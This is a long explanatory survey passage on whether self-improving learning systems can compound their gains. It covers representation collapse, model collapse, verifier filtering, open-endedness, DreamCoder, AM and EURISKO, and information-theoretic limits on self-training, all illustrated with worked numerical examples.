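Baird's method always converges, but it settles on different estimates from ordinary TD learning when the features can't represent the true values. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) describes the triad as a problem for algorithms whose computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights. An agent with more computation could avoid this problem by solving for the weights directly, which in the example means solving 0.98w = 0, but this is infeasible with a trillion weights. Sutton and Barto wrote that the best way to realise the potential of off-policy learning was "still a mystery".

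### An abstraction that its own data cannot expose

Features can vary from one situation to another and still omit important information. *SADL* (2026) credits Zeng and colleagues with the distinction between features that merely avoid collapse and features that carry information about how the world changes. A recent theorem shows how an agent can end up without information it needs and never discover that it is missing.

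*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026), a preprint from October, presents a theorem about an agent that learns its own abstraction, meaning a rule for which situations to treat as the same. The agent gives every situation a label and scores each candidate abstraction by how well that abstraction predicts its own next label. Before each episode, the agent picks the highest-scoring candidate and then acts using only that candidate's labels.

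The example has four situations, which can be pictured as a starting point, a red room, a blue room and a charger. Each episode begins with a robot moving to one of the two rooms at random. Turning left in the red room or right in the blue room sometimes takes the robot to the charger, where it stays and earns a reward of 1 per step. Otherwise, it goes to the red or blue room at random. In a ten-step episode, a correct turn succeeds with a probability of 1/32.

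The agent has a correct candidate abstraction, which gives each situation its own label, and a coarse one, which labels both rooms "room". With the correct abstraction, the agent must predict which room comes next, and it can't do better than guessing. Over ten moves that each end in a room, this abstraction therefore assigns the actual sequence a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The coarse abstraction predicts only "room" each time and assigns the resulting sequence of labels a probability of about 0.85. It scores far better because merging the rooms makes prediction easier, much as making features constant does.

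Once the robot uses the coarse abstraction, it can't choose its turn by the colour of the room. Either turn is then correct half the time, so the charger follows either one with probability 1/64. Given its labels, the robot is right to conclude that the two turns are equally good. More data of this kind won't contradict that conclusion, and no exploration rule will help if it also uses only the labels. The robot earns an average reward of about 0.54 per episode, while one that distinguished the rooms would earn about 1.05.

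Kandemir and Çelikok proved that the coarse abstraction wins permanently with a probability of at least 1 − δ, once the number of episodes exceeds

1 + 132H ln(8HK/δ)

where H is the length of an episode and K is the total number of episodes. For a million ten-step episodes and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 28,000. The constants are generous, so the agent would probably settle on the coarse abstraction much sooner. From then on, it loses at least H/128 of reward per episode on average. In this case the guaranteed loss is 0.08, well below the actual loss of 0.50.

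The usual protections don't rule out the coarse abstraction. Methods that prevent collapse to a constant don't affect it, because it still has three labels. Requiring the agent to predict rewards as well doesn't help, because the only reward is at the charger and both abstractions give the charger its own label.

Selecting abstractions by value does work. Kandemir and Çelikok use an existing algorithm, GOLF, which starts with every value function that any candidate abstraction can express. Each function should predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. GOLF compares each function's squared error with that of the best predictor of the same target from any abstraction. It discards functions that do much worse, then acts on the remaining function that predicts the highest value.

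Suppose the charger is worth 5 and another visit to a room is worth 0. A left turn is then worth 5/32, or about 0.156, in the red room and 0 in the blue one. A function based on the coarse abstraction must give both rooms the same value, and the best choice is 0.078. This adds about 0.006 to its average squared error. Over 10,000 left turns the extra error adds up to about 61, and with enough data it must exceed any fixed margin. Making the target easier to predict doesn't help the coarse abstraction, because a competing abstraction with finer labels is predicting the same target.

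GOLF's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so its average loss per episode approaches zero. To achieve this, GOLF needs only a target that all the candidates share. The target still depends on the agent's own estimate of the next value, so it doesn't have to come from outside.

This guarantee assumes that the correct abstraction is among the candidates, that each episode starts in the same situation, and that the reward depends only on the action and the correct abstract label. It limits lost reward but not computation, and searching through every value function that fits the data would be hard for a large agent. The guarantee extends to goals that change between episodes if the agent recalculates the rewards in its old experience to match the new goals, and if the correct abstraction still contains whatever those goals depend on.

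Predicting the raw camera image would also reveal the difference between the rooms, but it can mislead exploration. Kandemir and Çelikok examined this problem for active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent values information as well as reward. Suppose one corridor leads to a charger and another to a slightly less rewarding library with thousands of different book covers. The agent may keep choosing the library because every new cover teaches it something about covers. In their example, this happens even when the agent already has the correct abstraction. A different score measures how much information the present label and action give about the next label. Merging labels that the correct abstraction keeps apart never raises this score, but Kandemir and Çelikok know of no guarantee for an agent that selects by it.

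The negative result shows that this trap exists, but not that it is common. Kandemir and Çelikok built an environment in which the ignored difference is completely unpredictable but vital for choosing an action. In most houses, a robot in the kitchen will probably still be there a moment later, so distinguishing the rooms helps prediction. An agent that sometimes acted on the raw image could also discover the mistake. MuZero predicts values, which gives it a reason to distinguish the rooms, although the theorem for GOLF doesn't cover MuZero. Kandemir and Çelikok disclose that AI agents found the counterexamples for their negative results, but the main step here is easy to check by hand. It needs only the fact that a robot that can't use the room's colour is right half the time.

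### Models trained on their predecessors' outputs

A generative model can narrow its own data in a similar way, without choosing actions. Suppose developers train a model on real text, train a second model on text written by the first, and so on. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a finding by Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) that rare events disappear from the outputs of such a series and the models' behaviour narrows, an effect called model collapse.

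Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose 1% of real texts mention a certain bird, and each generation of a model trains on only 100 texts from the one before. The chance that none of the first 100 texts mention the bird is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none do, a model that copies the frequencies in its data will never mention the bird, and neither will any later generation. The chance that the bird has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%.

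*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error that build up over generations. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution however much data it has, and the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), researchers have observed collapse in models of images, code and language. Language models can stay fluent as they become less factually accurate, which can make the decline easy to miss.

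Earlier experiments on model collapse had usually replaced the old data with each new generation's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse no longer occurs if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it.

A model that learns only one number, such as an average temperature, shows why this helps. Let v be the expected squared error of an average computed from one batch of real readings. If each generation replaces the data with a new batch sampled from the previous model, it adds another v, and after 100 generations the error is 101v. If the batches accumulate, the newest makes up only a small share of the data, and its noise matters less and less. The error is then

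v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65v, even though the real readings become an ever smaller part of the total.

The error doesn't fall below v either, whereas it would have been v/101 if all 101 batches had been real. Accumulation preserves what the model learned from the first batch, but the synthetic batches add nothing to it. This is a much more modest result for a self-improving system than "collapse is avoidable" suggests.

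The two sides are easier to reconcile because they often mean different things by "collapse." Gerstgrasser and colleagues mainly mean an error that grows without limit. They distinguish this from outputs shrinking to one or a few kinds, outputs becoming uniform, and the amplification of earlier models' flaws. *Context Collapse* describes work on "strong model collapse," in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data grow. For example, if 1 in 1,000 temperature readings comes from a model that is 10 degrees too high, the average will end up 0.01 degrees too high, a small, bounded error that more data can't remove.

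Later research has mostly tried to establish when collapse happens. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) draws on earlier studies to conclude that whether retraining on synthetic data leads to collapse depends on how good the first model is, how much real data each generation keeps and how the amount of training data changes. It also cites evidence that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. *Context Collapse* notes criticism that many of the catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training setups. That criticism seems fair for a series of models that discards all its real data, since developers have little reason to do this. It is less reassuring for text collected from the internet, where developers may not know which parts a model wrote.

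### Whether the correction has to come from outside

Most of these remedies hold constant something the learner could otherwise change. The stop-gradient holds the next features constant during an update, GOLF makes all abstractions predict the same target, and accumulation keeps the original data. The exception is Baird's remedy, which depends on rewards to hold the estimates in place.

A system can sometimes learn features without a teacher or a reward, as in Tang and colleagues' work, but the sequence of situations still has to come from a real environment. If the robot learned its features only from sequences that its own model imagined, the features might avoid collapse but still represent the model's mistakes.

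Signals from the environment help only if the learning rule responds to them in the right way. In the two-situation example, the agent observes a true reward of zero at every step, but its estimates still grow a hundredfold. The robot with the coarse abstraction receives accurate images of both rooms, but the score it uses to choose an abstraction doesn't depend on their colour.

Checking for internal consistency can remove some errors, as R-Zero's majority votes did for a few rounds. But it isn't a sufficient test in general, because a wrong representation can be as consistent as a correct one. The coarse abstraction, for example, is wrong even though it is consistent with all the labels and rewards that the robot records while using it.

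A useful check doesn't have to come from a person or the physical world. The rules of Go and a proof-verifying program can both run on the same computer as the learner, but they are outside the cycle because training doesn't change them. Samuel's fixed piece-advantage term had a similar role, though it was a much cruder guide to good play.

Filtering a model's outputs with an external verifier before retraining can make the model better than its original training data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this in linear regression. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 90% are right. If the retrained model reproduces that mixture, the next round of filtering raises the share of right answers to almost 99%.

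That calculation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to catch every wrong answer. *NOVA* (2026) examines whether repeated retraining amplifies a verifier's errors, and whether it confines a model to the outputs that the verifier accepted early on. Suppose 99% of a model's answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of them, while the other 1% are wrong in a way that it always accepts. Each round of filtering and retraining then increases the ratio of wrong answers to right ones by a ninth. After 44 rounds, more than half of the model's answers are wrong, yet the verifier accepts about 95% of all answers. To notice the problem, developers would have to check some accepted answers by another method.

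## Whether improvement compounds from cycle to cycle

A learner with a sound verifier and full plasticity may still gain less from each cycle than from the one before. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 on some scale, and its first cycle adds 0.1. Its later gains could follow any of these rules:

| Rule for later gains | After 3 cycles | After 10 cycles | After 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
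| Each gain is 10% of the current level | 1.33 | 2.59 | 117 |
| Each gain is 0.1 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| The nth gain is 0.1 divided by n | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Each gain is half the one before | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Suppose a system starts with a capability of 1 and its first cycle adds 0.1. If every cycle adds 10% of current capability, improvement compounds, because each gain makes the next one larger. If every cycle adds 0.1, capability grows at a constant rate. If each gain is half the previous one, capability never passes 1.2. Shrinking gains don't prove that there is a ceiling, though. If the nth cycle adds 0.1/n, the gains shrink but their total has no upper limit, although capability takes 12,367 cycles to pass 2.

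Three cycles are too few to tell these cases apart, because compounding and constant gains differ by only 0.03 at that point, and the two shrinking rules differ by less than 0.01. Many experiments with self-training language models run for only a few cycles. Most of the gain in R-Zero's score came in the first cycle, and the score fell in the fourth, so improvement did not compound in that run.

Whether improvement compounds also depends on how much computation and time each cycle takes. If the gain and the computation it requires both grow by 10% per cycle, capability rises only in proportion to total computation. Constant gains per cycle can still compound over time if the cycles get shorter. If each cycle takes 10% less time than the last, 50 cycles fit into the time of 10 cycles at the original length.

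A fixed test can also hide compounding. Suppose a system solves one of a test's 100 problems and doubles that number every cycle. After seven cycles it solves them all, and its score stays at 100% even if its ability continues to double.

### Open-endedness

Researchers who hope for improvement without end often call it open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as successive versions of an agent's policy. The observer sees the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. If L(t, T) is the expected error of that prediction, the system is open-ended when it meets two conditions:

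- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is an even later artifact T′ that is harder to predict, so L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the sequence always helps, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t′ is later than t but before T.

A television showing random static fails the novelty criterion, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the static and has nothing left to discover. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of static, it fails the learnability criterion, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

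By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human players. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its play improved. An observer who already knew perfect play would have found nothing new in its successor, AlphaZero. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a pool of 25 billion possible task variants in a simulated world, was open-ended only for a while. Its novelty began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

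A system can have open-endedness or rising performance without the other. Capability that grows by exactly 10% per cycle compounds, but an observer who has worked out the rule can predict every future level, so nothing is novel. A number that moves up or down by 1 at random on every step isn't getting better at anything, but it meets both conditions for open-endedness. The expected squared error in predicting step T from step t is T − t, which grows as T gets later and shrinks as the observer sees more steps.

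Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing the error measure. An observer with no interest in random numbers would rule out this example, but the judgment then depends heavily on who is observing. An open-ended system can also have large gaps in ability. Hughes and colleagues note that reimplementations of AlphaZero lost to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

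### The argument for compounding

Sutton expects the OaK cycle to reinforce itself. The argument that such a cycle compounds has four premises:

1. An agent can build new features from the ones it has.
2. Useful features make further useful ones easier to find.
3. The gain from a new feature exceeds the cost of a larger feature set.
4. The agent stays able to learn.

Some combinations of old features are useful, despite the main objection that a combination contains no information the old features lacked. A weighted sum of old features adds nothing to a value function that is itself a weighted sum of them, but a feature that is active when exactly one of two others is active can help. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) goes further and defines open-endedness as the ability to search everything that a small set of basic operations can produce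 under rules for combining them. That set can be infinite, but even "turn left" and "turn right" make infinitely many sequences, almost none of them worth learning. Whether improvement compounds therefore depends mostly on whether useful features get easier to find.

It is doubtful that finding new features gets easier as an agent accumulates them, because the agent tends to find the easy ones first and the number of pairs it could try grows quickly. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. Suppose the number of useful pairs grows in proportion to the number of features, from 5 to 50. The share of pairs that are useful then falls from 1 in 9 to 1 in 99. Finding features becomes easier only if the agent gets more than 11 times better at choosing which pairs to try.

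As a feature set grows, the memory and computation it needs can also increase faster than its usefulness. A new feature adds only one weight to a weighted sum. But if every feature has its own option and option model, doubling the number of features multiplies the weights in those models by about eight. An agent can limit this growth by discarding weak features. It then improves only by replacing features with better ones, which become harder to find as the features it keeps get better.

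A network that loses plasticity becomes less able to learn new tasks. Continual backpropagation and similar methods can prevent this loss over thousands of tasks, but even preventing it completely would not be enough for improvement to compound, because a network that learns its 5,000th task only as well as its first is making constant gains, not growing ones.

If all four premises hold in every cycle, improvement continues, but how fast it grows depends on how strongly each gain affects the next. Suppose each gain is

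0.1 × (current capability)^p

After 50 cycles, capability reaches 117 with p = 1 and 6 with p = 0. With p = 0.5 it reaches about 12, so a system can compound and still stay fairly close to constant growth for a long time. With p = −1, every gain makes the next one smaller, but capability still reaches about 3.3 and keeps rising. Estimating p would require many cycles and a scale with no ceiling.

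Automating AI research is a different feedback loop, in which AI systems help design their successors. Better code or faster experiments can provide the feedback, even if no agent improves its own features.

### DreamCoder's growing library

DreamCoder is the best evidence that learned building blocks can make further ones easier to find. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that solves problems by writing programs from a library of routines. The routines have much the same role as features, since the system builds every solution from them. Each cycle has three phases:

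1. While "awake", DreamCoder searches for programs that solve its training tasks. A neural network, called the recognition network, looks at each task and ranks the routines likely to help.
2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms to expose parts they share. It then adds the parts that make the library and solutions shortest in total.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the recognition network, half on tasks it has solved and half on "dreams", which are problems made from random programs in the current library.

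Suppose a system has written one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number. Rewriting them exposes a shared routine that applies any operation to each item in a list. Later programs can call this routine instead of rebuilding it.

New routines often depend on earlier ones. In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. The sorting program made five calls to library routines, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program can be written with only the original functions, but it needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

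Ellis and colleagues note that search difficulty grows roughly as the number of likely choices at each step raised to the power of the program's length. If a task takes 12 calls, with 10 functions to choose from at each step, the search covers 10¹² programs. Adding ten routines that shorten the solution to 5 calls reduces this to 20⁵, or 3.2 million. If the recognition network then narrows the choice to 4 routines at each step, only 1,024 programs remain. But a growing library can also make unfamiliar problems harder. If the new routines don't shorten the original 12-call solution and the network can't rule them out, the search becomes 4,096 times as large.

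With a ten-minute limit, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterward. Its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that lacked either the recognition network or the ability to add routines, along with several other methods. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. In picture drawing and block-tower building, it solved nearly 100% of them, while none of the alternatives solved more than 60%.

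Some of those alternatives added whole solutions to the library without looking for shared parts. They solved fewer tasks, which suggests that the system has to break past solutions into reusable pieces rather than just store them.

Ellis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.79 between tasks solved and library depth, the number of layers of routines built on other routines. Some of this correlation may arise because both increase during training. Stronger evidence is that systems with a recognition network built deeper libraries than systems without one, and solved more tasks at any given depth. Better routines produce more instructive dreams for training the network, and a better-trained network solves more tasks, which supply material for new routines.

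These experiments support the first two premises within a single domain, but they can't show whether gains keep growing. The training tasks were a fixed set, usually of 100 to 200, and scores levelled off within 20 cycles. Levelling off reveals little about the method when a system already solves nearly every test problem. Ellis and colleagues say an important next step is to build agents that generate their own problems.

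### Why AM and EURISKO stalled

Two much older programs show what can happen without that kind of mutual help. AM, which Douglas Lenat introduced in 1976, explored mathematics using many heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some were used to propose topics, experiments and definitions, and others were used to judge whether the results were useful or interesting. AM added the concepts it found to its vocabulary, so it could build later concepts from earlier ones.

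AM stored mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs and made new ones by editing the code. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) explains that this worked at first because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so small edits often produced another meaningful concept. The paper attributes AM's ultimate limitation to an apparent inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

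Fixed heuristics could bring progress to an end. Suppose one in five of the program's proposals is worthwhile in the field its heuristics were written for, and this share halves with each new field because each lies further from the first. If the program makes the same number of proposals in each field, its gains also halve each time, and the total number of concepts it finds will never exceed twice the number it found in the first field.

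Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as another subject to explore, so it could change the process that produced its concepts. But Lenat and Brown found that small edits to a good heuristic written in Lisp almost always produced a useless one, so they designed a language better suited to expressing heuristics. If they were right, a representation that works well for generating new concepts can still be poorly suited to improving how a system finds them.

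Lenat's *EURISKO* reports extending the approach to several other kinds of task. The program's best-known success came in 1981, when it designed the winning fleet in a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. According to George Johnson, EURISKO discovered the design principles itself with some help from Lenat, so the win is hard to credit to the program alone. The larger hopes came to nothing, and Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) states that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

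Lenat and Brown's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and where it failed. A useful test would have been to give AM new human-written heuristics for a field where it had stalled. If it had started making discoveries again, missing heuristics would have been the likely cause of the stall.

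DreamCoder partly avoids AM's problem because it retrains its recognition network on the new library in every cycle, so its search adapts as the library changes. But Ellis and colleagues designed the search procedure and the rule for choosing new routines, and DreamCoder can't change either.

### Whether gradient descent makes good building blocks

DreamCoder's routines are separate pieces of code that any later program can call, but a neural network's features may be much harder to reuse. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training may give a network the right outputs but an internal structure poorly suited to further learning.

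Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the software varied the weights and connections of the parents' networks to make the next generation. There was no target picture, so people could choose whatever looked interesting.

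Kumar and colleagues took a network that had been bred to draw a skull and rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. The pictures looked identical, but the networks computed them very differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the later layers, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's layers were a patchwork that seemed to become symmetric only at the final output.

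The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, a single weight could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" describes the trained network as having a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts compute what should be one concept, and entangled because changing one concept also changes unrelated ones. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which computes each concept once and keeps unrelated concepts separate.

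Fracture would weaken compounding. If ten skills share one feature for addition, a single improvement to that feature helps all ten, but if each skill has its own copy, training has to make the same improvement ten times. Entanglement would also make each improvement harder, because training would have to repair whatever else the improvement disturbed.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network contains orderly features that are spread across many units and so don't show up in any single one. They looked for patterns across units and changed many weights at once in random directions. They still found disorder in the trained network, while the bred network kept producing recognisable variations.

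A stronger objection is that gradient descent, unlike random variation, adjusts all the weights together in a direction that reduces the error. The trained network might therefore learn a second skull quickly even though random changes ruin the first. There is also evidence that features trained by gradient descent can help later learning. In experiments by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, practice on other languages initially helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster.

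The comparison also can't show what made the bred network orderly, because the two networks differed in several ways at once. The bred network grew gradually, people chose which versions survived, and nobody had decided in advance that it should draw a skull. The trained network had a fixed structure and had to match a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain and limit their claim to gradient descent with a fixed structure and a single objective. They add that evolution toward a fixed goal would probably cause fracture too.

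It is even less clear whether large language models have this problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3's ability to add small numbers depended on which objects it was counting, as one would expect if it had learned several separate versions of counting. They acknowledge that such signs can fade in larger models but argue that the fracture may remain, since a network can give all the right answers and still be fractured. This is a fair point, but it means better behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, so to test it researchers would have to examine the features or measure how well the model learns something new.

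Two later papers take up these questions. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies how networks adapt after their first training, using Picbreeder as one source of well-organised networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to make gradient descent produce better-organised features by adding a second training objective. This objective is based on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input) and is meant to encourage the regular patterns of activity found in Picbreeder networks. If this works on larger tasks, fracture may come from the usual training objective, and developers could correct it without giving up gradient descent.

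### Growth through memory alone

A system can also accumulate skills without changing its network's features. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of three agents that explore separate copies of the same Minecraft world. Each agent uses a language model with fixed weights to set goals and write short programs that control its character. At the end of each game day, the agent reviews what happened, saves reusable programs as skills and repairs skills that failed. The other agents can use its skills starting the next day, and every two days the system merges the agents' written lessons into a shared store.

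The researchers' main growth curve is almost straight, although they write that "the group's knowledge compounds". With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model, the library available to each agent averaged 47.8 skills on day 10, 90.3 on day 20 and 132.5 on day 30. It grew by 42.5 skills in the second ten days and 42.2 in the last ten, so having more skills didn't make the agents write new ones faster. One would expect this if the same unchanging model wrote a few skills every day.

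The number of skills is a crude measure, since later skills could be more powerful than earlier ones. The agents did use the library, and across the four language models, 62% to 65% of skill calls were to skills written by another agent. Momennejad and Raileanu would probably still call much of this reuse episodic. They argue that replaying a stored skill in a similar situation is different from breaking it into parts that can solve new kinds of problem, and they criticize Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent that also stores skills as code, on these grounds.

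Death rates measure performance more directly, and they followed no common pattern. With two of the language models, the agents died less often as the 30 days went on. The rate stayed roughly flat with DeepSeek and rose with GLM-5.3. With all four models, the agents died less often on average than agents with no persistent memory. But agents that progress further also reach more dangerous places, so they may have become more skilled even where the death rate stayed flat or rose.

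Results on the harder milestones suggest that the stored knowledge did help. With DeepSeek, 6 of 30 agents obtained obsidian, a material for building a portal, and 4 used a portal to enter a dangerous region called the Nether. None of the 30 agents without persistent memory reached either milestone. When Yuan and colleagues turned off sharing between agents, 2 obtained obsidian and 1 reached the Nether. These numbers are too small to show how much sharing contributed, and the researchers say their tests can't show which component mattered most.

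They also doubled the length of one run to 60 days, using a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. One of the three agents reached a further milestone, obtaining obsidian, on day 54, while a group without persistent memory stopped progressing from day 40. A single run isn't enough to establish how the rate of progress changes over time.

In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave new agents using GLM-5.3-Flash the knowledge that a DeepSeek group had collected in 30 days. These agents died an average of 19.7 times each, compared with 25.7 for agents that started from nothing, and seven of nine found diamonds instead of three. Stored knowledge can therefore benefit a different model without retraining. It gives the new group a head start, but the group's improvement compounds only if the inherited knowledge also helps it learn faster afterward.

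## Limits set by information, computation and the size of the world

A system whose improvements build on each other for a while may still reach a limit that no redesign can remove. Researchers have proposed three such limits, some firmer than others. First, a system that learns only from its own outputs gains no new information about the world. Second, the number of possible features grows faster than an agent can test them. Third, every agent is far smaller than the world it acts in.

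### What a closed system can learn

Suppose a robot's charger is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, four upstairs and four downstairs. Three yes-or-no answers would locate it, so the robot lacks 3 bits of information. Learning that the charger is upstairs supplies 1 bit. If the robot then trains on a million imagined trips around the house, it will still have four rooms to search.

The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Let X be a fact about the world, D the data a system has received, and Z whatever the system computes from D, however much randomness the computation uses. Then

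I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The proof counts the information in D and Z together in two ways. Starting from D gives I(X; D), and Z adds nothing to it, because Z came from D. Starting from Z gives I(X; Z), and D adds zero or more. The two totals are equal, so I(X; Z) can't be the larger.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to self-training. If each version of a model writes all the training data for the next, no version can have more information about X than the one before.

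The inequality allows the model to stay level, but it usually declines, which Li and colleagues attribute to finite samples and imperfect training. They describe a judge model that had to work out what a user wanted in a reply and then decide whether the reply complied. They repeatedly retrained it on its own outputs and gave it the same replies to judge each time. It accepted fewer in every round, until it rejected nearly all of them, though the paper gives no figures. The inequality doesn't predict the direction of this drift, because it would also allow a judge to end up accepting everything.

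An outside signal S raises the bound:

I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; present model) + I(X; S given the present model)

A right-or-wrong verdict supplies at most 1 bit of information. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the average verdict supplies at most 0.08 bits, because "wrong" was almost certain. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks signals by the ceiling they allow. Running code and checking proofs allow the highest ceiling, trained judges allow a lower one, and signals from inside the model allow the lowest.

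Li and colleagues stress that the signal must not drift along with the model, and they count a frozen judge as an outside signal. But a frozen copy of the original model shouldn't count, because it could restore information that later versions had lost but can't make any of them better than the original.

### Information that a system has but can't yet use

AlphaZero received the rules of Go, chess and shogi, played against itself, and became superhuman at all three. This result doesn't violate the inequality, because the rules already determine the best move in every position.

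In a smaller game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The rules contain all the information needed for perfect play, but most people need a while to discover that they should always leave a multiple of four. Mutual information doesn't account for the time and effort a computation takes, so by this measure a beginner who has heard the rules has as much information about perfect play as an expert.

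*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that similar limits hold when information is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But these limits can be very high. Perfect play in Go, for example, contains hardly more information than the rules, because a short program could find it by checking every possible game, although no computer could finish running that program.

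The information ceiling therefore limits only some kinds of knowledge. The robot can't work out which upstairs room holds the charger just by thinking. But if it has a map and the charger's location, it can work out the shortest route without another observation, and it could keep improving its routes for as long as better ones exist.

Li and colleagues' criterion fits mathematics poorly for the same reason. They treat a proof checker as a source of outside information. But the axioms and rules of logic determine the checker's verdicts, so a model that already has them gains no information, in the strict sense, from those verdicts. It gains the result of a computation that it couldn't perform reliably itself.

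### The gap between checking and generating

A model can also use some of its hidden information without an outside checker if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the average score of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the average score of all its answers.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, and when it checks its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 32 right and 24 wrong, so 57% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 17 points over the original 40%. Retraining can turn this gap into better answers only if the answers vary in quality, the check accepts good ones more often than bad ones, and the retrained model reproduces the mix of kept answers.

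Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in several families, mostly on mathematics problems. The smallest models gained nothing with almost every method of checking. The relative gap is the gap as a share of the possible improvement, or 17 points out of 60 in the example. When larger models reasoned step by step before scoring answers, this relative gap rose with the computation used in their original training. The gap also grew when a stronger model checked the answers and shrank when a stronger model wrote them, probably because its mistakes were harder to spot.

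On trivia questions the gap was below 1 point for every model. Checking a completed Sudoku is generally far easier than solving one, yet on small four-by-four puzzles most models gained nothing from checking. The models with up to 7 billion weights couldn't check well enough to benefit, but Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. So checking has to be easier for the particular model, which a proof that it is easier in principle doesn't guarantee.

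When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The example suggests one reason. If the checker always gives the same answer the same verdict, every answer that passes the first round also passes the second. The gap is then zero, although 43% of the answers are still wrong. Part of the measured improvement came from models learning to put their answers in the required format.

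Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, later traced how the gap develops for facts. They trained eight models on paraphrases of 150 facts they had invented, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. Training on unrelated facts then damaged their ability to state the invented facts much more than their ability to confirm them.

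This result and the one on trivia seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues mainly gave the model a candidate answer to check, while Song and colleagues had it check its own answers. If a model never produces the right name, its checker has no correct answer to accept. Davidson and colleagues also found that the check itself can fail. After they trained models on a changed fact, the models stated the new version but often confirmed both the old and new versions. A checker that confirms both can't filter out outdated answers.

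### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a self-improving model gains through "sharpening", in which training moves probability toward the answers the original model already scores highest. In their simplest version, the score is the logarithm of the probability the original model gives to the whole answer.

Finding the highest-scoring answer can be difficult because a model writes one token at a time. Suppose its first word is "left" with probability 60%, followed by one of three equally likely endings, or "right" with probability 40%, followed by a single possible ending. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces an answer with a probability of 20%, but the most likely whole answer begins with "right" and has a probability of 40%. Sampling five answers and keeping the most probable finds it 92% of the time, and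 training on the result lets the model give that answer on the first attempt.

In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers and kept the most probable one. This often worked better than choosing the most likely word at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved performance in the cases they tried.

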